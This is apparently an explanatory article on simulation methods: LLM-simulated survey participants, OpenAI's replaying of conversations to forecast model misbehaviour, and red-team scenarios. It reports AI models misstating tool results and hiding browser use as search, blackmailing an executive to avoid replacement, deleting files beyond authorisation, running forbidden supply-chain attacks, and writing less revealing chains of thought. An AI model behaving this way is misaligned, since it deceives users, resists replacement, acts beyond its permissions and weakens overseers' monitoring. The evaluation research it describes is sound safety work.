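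All three language models were small, and their makers have since replaced them, so newer models may estimate effects better. Anyone who claims that they do would have to show that the newer models' estimates of effects are more accurate, since realistic answers are not evidence of that.

### Remembered results

A model may predict an experiment correctly because the result was in its training text. The digital twins, for example, were tested on the default effect, which is people's tendency to keep an option that has already been selected for them. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version that Peng and colleagues had designed. A researcher who tested them only on the classic version would have concluded that they behave like people.

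Unpublished studies avoid this problem for now. The problem could get worse if researchers publish simulated findings and developers then train new models on them. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which synthetic data produce results that shape the next generation of synthetic data.

### Wording and settings

A language model's answers can change a lot with details that people would ignore, such as the format of a prompt, and barely change with details that matter to people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes a study in which moral dilemmas were reworded to look almost the same but mean something different. People changed their judgements, while the models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions.

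Cummins also measured how much a researcher's choices affect the result. He took 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He simulated them in 252 defensible ways, using nine models at various settings, three amounts of demographic information, and three ways of dividing the questions between prompts.

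Among the real participants, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. In the simulations, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with the temperature at 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gave a correlation of 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18. A researcher who expected a positive correlation, a negative one or none could have found a set-up that produced that result.

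Some of this spread would occur with any sample of 85. When Cummins split the real participants in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the typical error was 0.24, about the same as the 0.26 for the simulations. But the simulations run at temperature zero, where chance plays little part, also covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78. He also found no set-up that was good at everything, and those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be worse at estimating the correlation.

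Cummins found the same problem in published work. An influential 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues had reported that silicon samples reproduced the pattern of associations in American survey data. When Cummins repeated part of the study in 66 ways, the match with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### The case for simulated participants

Anthis and colleagues think that researchers can overcome these problems and that simulated participants are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. Their case is strongest when simulation is compared with intuition, which researchers usually rely on to choose their materials before an experiment, perhaps with advice from colleagues. A simulation can be better than intuition even if it is a poor substitute for the experiment. GPT-4 forecast effects at least as well as people did, and according to Bickley, combining its forecasts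 with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

Evidence also suggests that the method can improve. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before the training. This is progress on the lack of variety, one of the main weaknesses, though Li and Ji's results are a reason to check the effects separately.

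In a 2025 Stanford article, Anthis predicted that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. The 2026 results support using simulations to rank treatments by their average effect, but not yet to measure the size of an effect or to replace particular people.

### A defensible procedure

Researchers should first test the simulator on experiments like the one they are planning, using results that were unpublished when the model was trained. They should compare the predicted effects with the measured ones, using one set of past experiments to choose the prompt and another to test it. If the predicted effects are consistently twice as large as the measured ones, researchers can halve the predictions.

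Researchers should then record the model and its exact version, the temperature, the prompts and the number of answers per persona before simulating the new study. Companies can change or withdraw their models without notice, so a model that researchers can download and keep is easier for others to check.

The output can help researchers choose which treatments to test on people. If predicted and real effects are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.85, the simulation will rank the better of two randomly chosen treatments higher about 82% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, it will do so about 63% of the time. Versions of the same message are usually more alike than randomly chosen treatments, so choosing between them is harder. Testing a few treatments that the simulation ranked low is also worthwhile, because otherwise nobody will find out if those rankings were wrong.

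### Correcting the simulation with real people

Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a human sample when they analyze their data. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Researchers using it simulate the people in their human sample and a much larger number of others from the same population. They compare the real and simulated answers for the human sample to measure the simulator's error, then remove that error from their estimate.

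Suppose they test the text about flooding on 400 people, with 200 in each group, and simulate another 10,000. (These numbers are invented.)

| | With text | Without text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers from 400 people | 54.5 | 51.0 | 3.5 |
| Simulated answers for the same 400 | 57.0 | 50.5 | 6.5 |
| Simulated answers for 10,000 others | 58.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |

The simulated effect is smaller for the 400 than for the 10,000. This suggests that, by chance, the people who read the text were a little less inclined to support the tax than those who didn't, so the real estimate of 3.5 is probably too low. The corrected estimate is

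human effect + λ × (simulated effect for the 10,000 − simulated effect for the 400)

where λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. With λ at 0.4, this is 3.5 + 0.4 × (8.0 − 6.5) = 4.1. If the model exaggerated both simulated effects by another 10 points, they would be 18.0 and 16.5, and the corrected estimate would still be 4.1.

The best λ depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals' answers. With a very large simulated sample, the best λ is the correlation between real and simulated answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the real answers and divided by that of the simulated ones. If the correlation is 0.2, as it was for the digital twins, and the standard deviations are 20 and 10, λ is 0.4. The standard error of the effect then falls from 2.00 points to 1.96, as if the researchers had tested 208 people in each group instead of 200. Setting λ to 1 would raise the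 standard error to 2.06, which is worse than ignoring the simulation.

The gain here comes from predicting which people will give higher answers than others, and the twins did badly at this. The model's success with average effects doesn't help, because the human sample already provides an unbiased average. The twins did much better on some questions, such as the feeling of lacking control, where the correlation was 0.555. At that level, 200 people in each group would be equivalent to about 284.

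van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several versions of this correction improve precision, including one that sets the weight separately for each group. They also provide software that helps researchers choose a version and divide their budget between people and predictions. In the flooding study, suppose each participant costs $5 and each simulated answer costs one cent. The 10,400 simulated answers cost $104. With a correlation of 0.2, they do the work of 16 extra participants, who would have cost $80. With a correlation of 0.555, they do the work of about 168, who would have cost $840.

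## Replaying real conversations to forecast an AI model's behaviour

Language models imitate individual people poorly, but a company testing a candidate model doesn't need simulated users if it has real users' messages. It can take conversations from its current model, delete the last reply, and have the candidate write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then counted how often the models did.

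This kind of test uses the real candidate model and real users' messages in a simulated setting. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, but the candidate receives them as if they were its own. If the candidate uses a tool, such as a web search, it may get a different result than the real tool would have returned. The conversation also stops after one new reply, so the test doesn't show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

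### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
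4. The researchers fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model follows it to label every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Most safety tests have no equivalent of the fifth step. If a model fails 4% of a set of deliberately difficult prompts, that gives no definite prediction of how often it will fail for users, because the test doesn't measure how often they write such prompts.

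Write r(X) for the rate of some misbehaviour when model X is in real use, and r(X → Y) for its rate when X replies to conversations from the older model Y. The forecast is

r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

The theory being tested here is that people will use the new model in much the same ways as the old one, and that it will reply in the simulated setting as it would in the real one. This is not a theory of how the model works. The first assumption has the same weakness as Waymo's replays of human crashes, because if a new model attracts new uses, the old conversations won't contain them.

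The fifth step tests the simulation but not the graders. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after the release, the forecast will match the observed rate, but both will be half the true rate. Researchers therefore have to validate the graders separately. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for earlier safety reports.

### The test on GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they reply. The researchers included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files,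 so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Two other forecasts served as baselines. The first came from Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used before releases, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories. The second was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.

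The team preregistered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, and both corrections made those forecasts stronger.

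### Up or down

In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

The gap between 12 and 7 depends largely on one category. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts. The test therefore predicted no direction, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10. If we also include small changes, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24. The misses on extremism are still failures, because a test that every model passes can't show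 that one of them has become worse. But they are little help in comparing the two methods when the prompts do catch some unsafe answers.

Only four of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all four, while Challenging Prompts predicted two. The researchers made their predictions for the other nine after the models had been released.

### How often

A forecast of the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the study, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

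| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

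The first row is the method's best result. False accounts of tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, which was already clear from the previous model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from the previous model.

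The preregistered test was stricter. It gave each forecast p a penalty according to how improbable p made the observed rate θ:

penalty = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower penalty than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The study therefore does not support the preregistered claim that deployment simulation would beat "no change" (p = 0.66). Common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine this average. Relative to "no change", the simulation's poor forecast in the fourth row of the table raised its average penalty slightly more than its excellent forecast in the first row lowered it.

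Williams and colleagues answer that the simulation did better on the changes that mattered. It was closer than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Large changes do matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model, but the company can't tell beforehand which rates will change. Picking out the categories with large changes afterwards also handicaps "no change", which is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them.

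The simulation had a lower penalty than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and a lower average penalty (p = 0.047). Because the researchers corrected the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat this result as confirmation. The 6 March forecasts, the only ones for GPT-5.4 that they completed before the model's release, did not clearly beat either rival.

### Calculator hacking

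The last row of the table has the largest error. OpenAI calls this misbehaviour calculator hacking, and it first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period. Their automated audit later found the behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the real release. They describe this as limited evidence because it is only one, fairly common behaviour.

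For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations from after the release. This lets them split the error in two:

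forecast / observed = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulated setting on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in traffic. The second compares simulated replies with real ones on the same traffic, so it measures how closely the simulated setting matches the real one. The two errors can also cancel each other out.

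If the setting had been perfect, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Traffic can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and the setting must explain a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the real ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

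So the assumption about traffic held up fairly well, but the one about the setting did not. This is encouraging for OpenAI, which can improve its simulated setting but can't control what people will ask. However, all these releases were similar products only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show what would happen if a new model could do something quite different from the old one.

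Traffic also changes between releases. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so the variation may not all come from users. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

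### Whether the model notices

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. The study measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Two monitors checked the model's reasoning, one for statements that its alignment was being tested and the other for any thoughts about how it might be graded or overseen.

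| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The standard tests were mostly easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from people who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

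In the study, simulated conversations looked no more like tests to GPT-5.2 than real ones did. This is a little weaker than the claim in The Decoder's news report on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested". GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a candidate model continues conversations containing another model's replies. The candidate might notice that those replies are not in its own style, which this comparison could not have detected.

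### Simulating the tools

Fidelity is much harder to achieve when the model is an agent, meaning it acts through tools as well as writing replies. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, change them and send requests over the network. By the time of the test, the files and websites have changed. Giving the candidate access to the live systems would solve this, but the candidate could then delete data or leak secrets during the test.

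The researchers instead used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this simulator writes what the tool would have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate.

The simulator had four aids:

- a record of the original task, so that the same command could get the same result, including any temporary failure
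- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a searchable collection of earlier commands and their results
- access to some network services, for reading only

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated version of the final stage of a task, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated version 50% of the time.

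This result depends on the quality of the judge, since a better one might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol and the simulated version won 42% of the time. The candidate was also different, so the change of judge may not explain the difference in results.

The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks and compared how often it misbehaved with the real records. The rates were similar, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". This is the more useful check because a simulation can look convincing and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, just as realistic simulated survey answers can give the wrong treatment effect.

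The record of the original task helps most when the candidate does roughly what the old model did, and this weakness is hard to avoid. If the candidate takes a very different path, the simulator has to invent more of the results, and a new kind of misbehaviour seems most likely in these cases.

### Failures too rare to find

Suppose that a simulation of 100,000 conversations contains no case of some failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is

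(1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. This is the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars. For a service that sends a billion replies a week, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 failures a week.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance that it appears at least once is

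1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

For a 95% chance of seeing it, the researchers would need about 30 million conversations.

OpenAI's post puts the method's detection limit at one case in 200,000 messages. The study's limit for new kinds of misbehaviour is nearly six times as high, at 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

The two figures measure different things. At the post's limit, a failure would occur once on average in a sample of 200,000 conversations, and 37% of the time it would not occur at all. That might be enough to detect a known misbehaviour that has its own grader. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect an unknown misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. At a rate of one in 35,000, it would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour,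 which brings the risk of missing at least one to 5%.

Those 700,000 conversations were real ones from after GPT-5.4's release, and the audit found nothing new in them. To find new misbehaviour before a release, a company has to search the simulated replies. With 200,000 of those, the same rule gives a limit of about one in 10,000. For problems that nobody has thought of, this is more realistic than one in 200,000, but it still assumes that the audit never misses a problem that occurs ten times.

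Researchers can look for rarer failures by simulating more of the conversations in which they expect trouble. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of traffic, and occurs in one in 100,000 of them. Its overall rate is then one in 10 million. If the researchers simulate a million conversations about medicines, they should see about ten cases, and they can divide the observed rate by 100 to get the overall rate. But they have to know which kinds of conversation to simulate. The method also can't find a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked if the old conversations never call for that ability. Both the study and the post therefore recommend keeping other tests for rare and severe failures, including red-teaming.

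### A public substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's main test, because they have neither the conversations nor the observed rates. They could instead replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their conversations without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

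Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. WildChat forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, even though the conversations are older than the behaviour, which is evidence that old messages can bring out a new model's faults.

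WildChat forecasts were much worse for six categories that matter most when a model works as an agent, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello, so a model has little chance to misuse a tool or misreport a long piece of work.

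Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, which the graders use to judge dishonesty. Williams and colleagues found that without it, the average error for these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But the loss of accuracy was uneven, and in Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error for hiding uncertainty roughly tripled.

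Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For 11 of these models, they had scores from Petri, a tool made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that tests models in invented scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because Petri is designed to find severe misbehaviour and WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which of two explanations is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chat may also behave well when the stakes are high, or everyday faults, such as made-up facts, may largely determine Petri's overall scores. In the second case, the agreement would be little evidence about severe misbehaviour.

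### Later releases

OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation, and some of the later forecasts are hard to check. For GPT-5.5, the replayed conversations showed increases in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human. OpenAI suggested that its graders might be raising more false alarms for the new model, and planned to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the model's safety report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a company without time to investigate has to assume the worst until it has investigated. This is a reasonable rule for a safety test, because otherwise the company could dismiss any unwelcome forecast as a measurement error.

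Comparing the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates might have settled the matter, but according to the report for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had by then changed its simulation too much for the comparison to be fair. OpenAI says it will prioritise such comparisons in future. Improving the simulation is sensible, but a company that does so between the forecast and the outcome can no longer test the forecast fairly unless it keeps the old version and runs it again after the release.

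For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated replies from both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to conversations from GPT-5.5, and used the difference between the two simulations as the forecast. As with treatment effects, taking the difference removes only the errors that both simulations share. The effect of an unrealistic browser tool could well depend on how much each model uses it, so it may not cancel out.

This comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that poor responses about mental health would fall by about the same proportion. OpenAI called a change significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not adjust for the number of categories. If 20 categories had no real change, about two would still count as significant, so a single significant result is weak evidence.

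The simulation of coding work within OpenAI gave a clearer warning. Compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, though these were still rare. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and force-removed working files from them.

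The next forecast was more favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. In its earlier simulations of coding work, OpenAI judged misbehaviour largely from the chain of thought. If it did so again, the flags could have halved because Astra behaves better, because its reasoning reveals less, or both. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra keeps more closely to what users have authorised, which supports the first explanation. Regrading the same tasks from the agents' actions alone would help to separate the two explanations.

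## Testing AI models in invented scenarios

In ordinary use, a chatbot rarely has access to a company's email, a secret it could exploit and a reason to exploit it, all in the same conversation. Researchers have to invent such a situation to find out what a model would do in it. This is a form of red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves badly.

A well-designed scenario is based on a theory that a particular cause, such as a conflict between a model's instructions and its employer's new plans, makes the model fail. The testers build a situation that contains this cause and predict what the model will do. They also predict that the behaviour will vanish if they remove the cause and change nothing else. They write the situation but not the model's response, so their predictions can turn out to be wrong.

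Suppose the claim is that a bookkeeping agent will falsify figures when it has no honest way to meet its target. Testing this takes six steps:

1. State the claim, including the result that would count against it.
2. Write the scenario, with a company, its accounts, a target that the agent can't reach and a way to alter entries. The agent should also be able to report that it missed the target.
3. Write comparison conditions, such as the same accounts with an easy target.
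4. Run each condition many times, because the model's output is partly random.
5. Score every run by a rule chosen beforehand. Altering an entry might count, for example, while considering it and deciding against it would not.
6. Have people read transcripts, including some from runs in which the scoring found nothing wrong.

If the agent falsifies figures in 30 of 100 runs with the impossible target and in 4 of 100 with the easy one, making the target impossible accounts for about 26 of the 30 percentage points, give or take 10, and something else must explain the other 4.

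Testers can easily skip the last step, but automatic scores can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A run that a program scores as a success may therefore not show the skill the testers wanted to measure. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

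### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known example is Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which means a model deliberately harming the organisation it works for. *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (TechTalks, 2025) reports that, under enough pressure, leading models in simulated companies chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep operating.

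In the main scenario, the model managed email at a fictional company and had instructions to advance American industry. It read messages showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The model could send emails, and nobody suggested that it use blackmail.

The researchers suspected that the conflict of goals and the threat of replacement caused the blackmail, so they tested each alone, both together and neither. With neither, the models still found out about the affair, but none blackmailed the executive. Either cause alone was enough to make some models do it.

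With both causes present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The one-point difference among the last three models is therefore too small to distinguish them, but the first two clearly used blackmail more often.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. If a model doesn't realise that it is an email agent, not blackmailing anyone isn't evidence of restraint. In an adapted version of the scenario, their blackmail rates were 9% and 1%, respectively.

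In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and 6.5% of those it said were tests. The model may behave worse when it thinks the consequences are real. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call a run real may also have led it towards blackmail.

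The main objection to the study is that the scenario forced the model's choice by closing off legitimate ways to protect its goal and putting the means of blackmail among a handful of emails. The researchers acknowledged limiting the model's options to failure or harm, and said that putting the important facts so close together might have made blackmail unusually obvious. They replied that a model in that position should accept failure, and that they knew of no such case in real use.

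I think the objection undermines the percentages but not the main finding. The executive's secret was also in the control condition, so its presence alone does not explain the blackmail. But the control was a mild test, because it gave the model no reason to act against anyone. A better comparison would keep both causes and add an honest way out, such as a director who answers appeals. If blackmail then disappeared, the claim would have to be that models resort to blackmail when they have no other way to protect their goals.

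Anthropic has since reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards do not blackmail anyone in this test. This is encouraging, but the scenario has been widely discussed online, so later models have probably read about it in training. A company can also train its models to behave well in similar situations. A more convincing test would keep the conflict and the threat but change everything else, for example by putting the model in charge of a hospital's appointments and giving it a different kind of secret.

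### Letting models write and score the scenarios

Writing a scenario by hand takes a long time, so researchers have automated much of the work. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which one language model makes up the results when another, the agent, uses a tool. If the agent tries to transfer money, for example, the first model writes the bank's response. A third model then judges whether the agent did anything dangerous. The first version covered 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could really happen.

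With Petri, which the previous section compared with replayed conversations, a researcher writes a short instruction, such as to see whether the model will help hide a fraud. An automated auditor then holds a long conversation with the model under test, simulating the users and tools, and Petri scores and summarises the model's behaviour. Anthropic says this lets researchers test many separate hypotheses with only minutes of hands-on work for each. For the first release, in October 2025, Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 models.

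A scenario can mislead researchers about why a model acts as it does. In tests from that release, some models tried to report their employers for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have responded partly to details in the story, such as secret memos and worried employees, and not just to the harm. Researchers can detect this with a comparison condition that keeps the story but makes the offence harmless.

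Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make the tests harder to recognise. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the model under test separately, and adds a component called Dish to make the tests more realistic.

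Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that measures one behaviour chosen by the researcher, whereas Petri explores many possible problems. Bloom generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and measures how often and how severely it appears. Gupta and colleagues published results for four behaviours in 16 models. They also report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own hand-labelled judgements and that it reliably separates ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave.

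Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10 of 1,000 transcripts, and the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts. It will flag about 9 real cases and 20 false ones. If the judge wrongly flags a few more transcripts from one model than from another, this may look like a difference in behaviour. Researchers can correct for this by having people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each model.

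Bloom's frequencies are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. But they don't show how often users will encounter the behaviour, and neither do failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts.

### Attacks on a simulated internet

Some scenarios test whether a model can do something, and others test whether it will do it without permission. AISI has recently run both kinds of test on OpenAI's models.

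Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI told AI models to take control of part of the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

This is strong evidence of ability, but the network was easier to attack than a similar real one might be. It had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, the models might have done better with a larger budget or a person helping them.

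In a September 2026 test, AISI gave each model a security task in a simulation that also contained software outside the permitted scope. It watched for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build on or install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The test involved no live systems, and the filters that normally block this activity were off.

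Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so Astra's higher rate is unlikely to be chance. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 is much less certain. If those two models had the same true rate, all three attacks would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

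Astra might have misunderstood what it was allowed to attack. To test this, AISI also reworded the task to limit it to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on targets not on the list, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, although they may account for some of the original rate.

The simulated user may also have contributed to the attacks. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A real supervisor might have refused, so the 29.2% depends partly on a reply that AISI wrote. Running the same scenario with a clear refusal would show whether a model attacks only when nobody stops it or also after a person has said no.

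AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. AISI concludes from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Information from those incidents helped in designing the tests, but AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

### Five simulated towns

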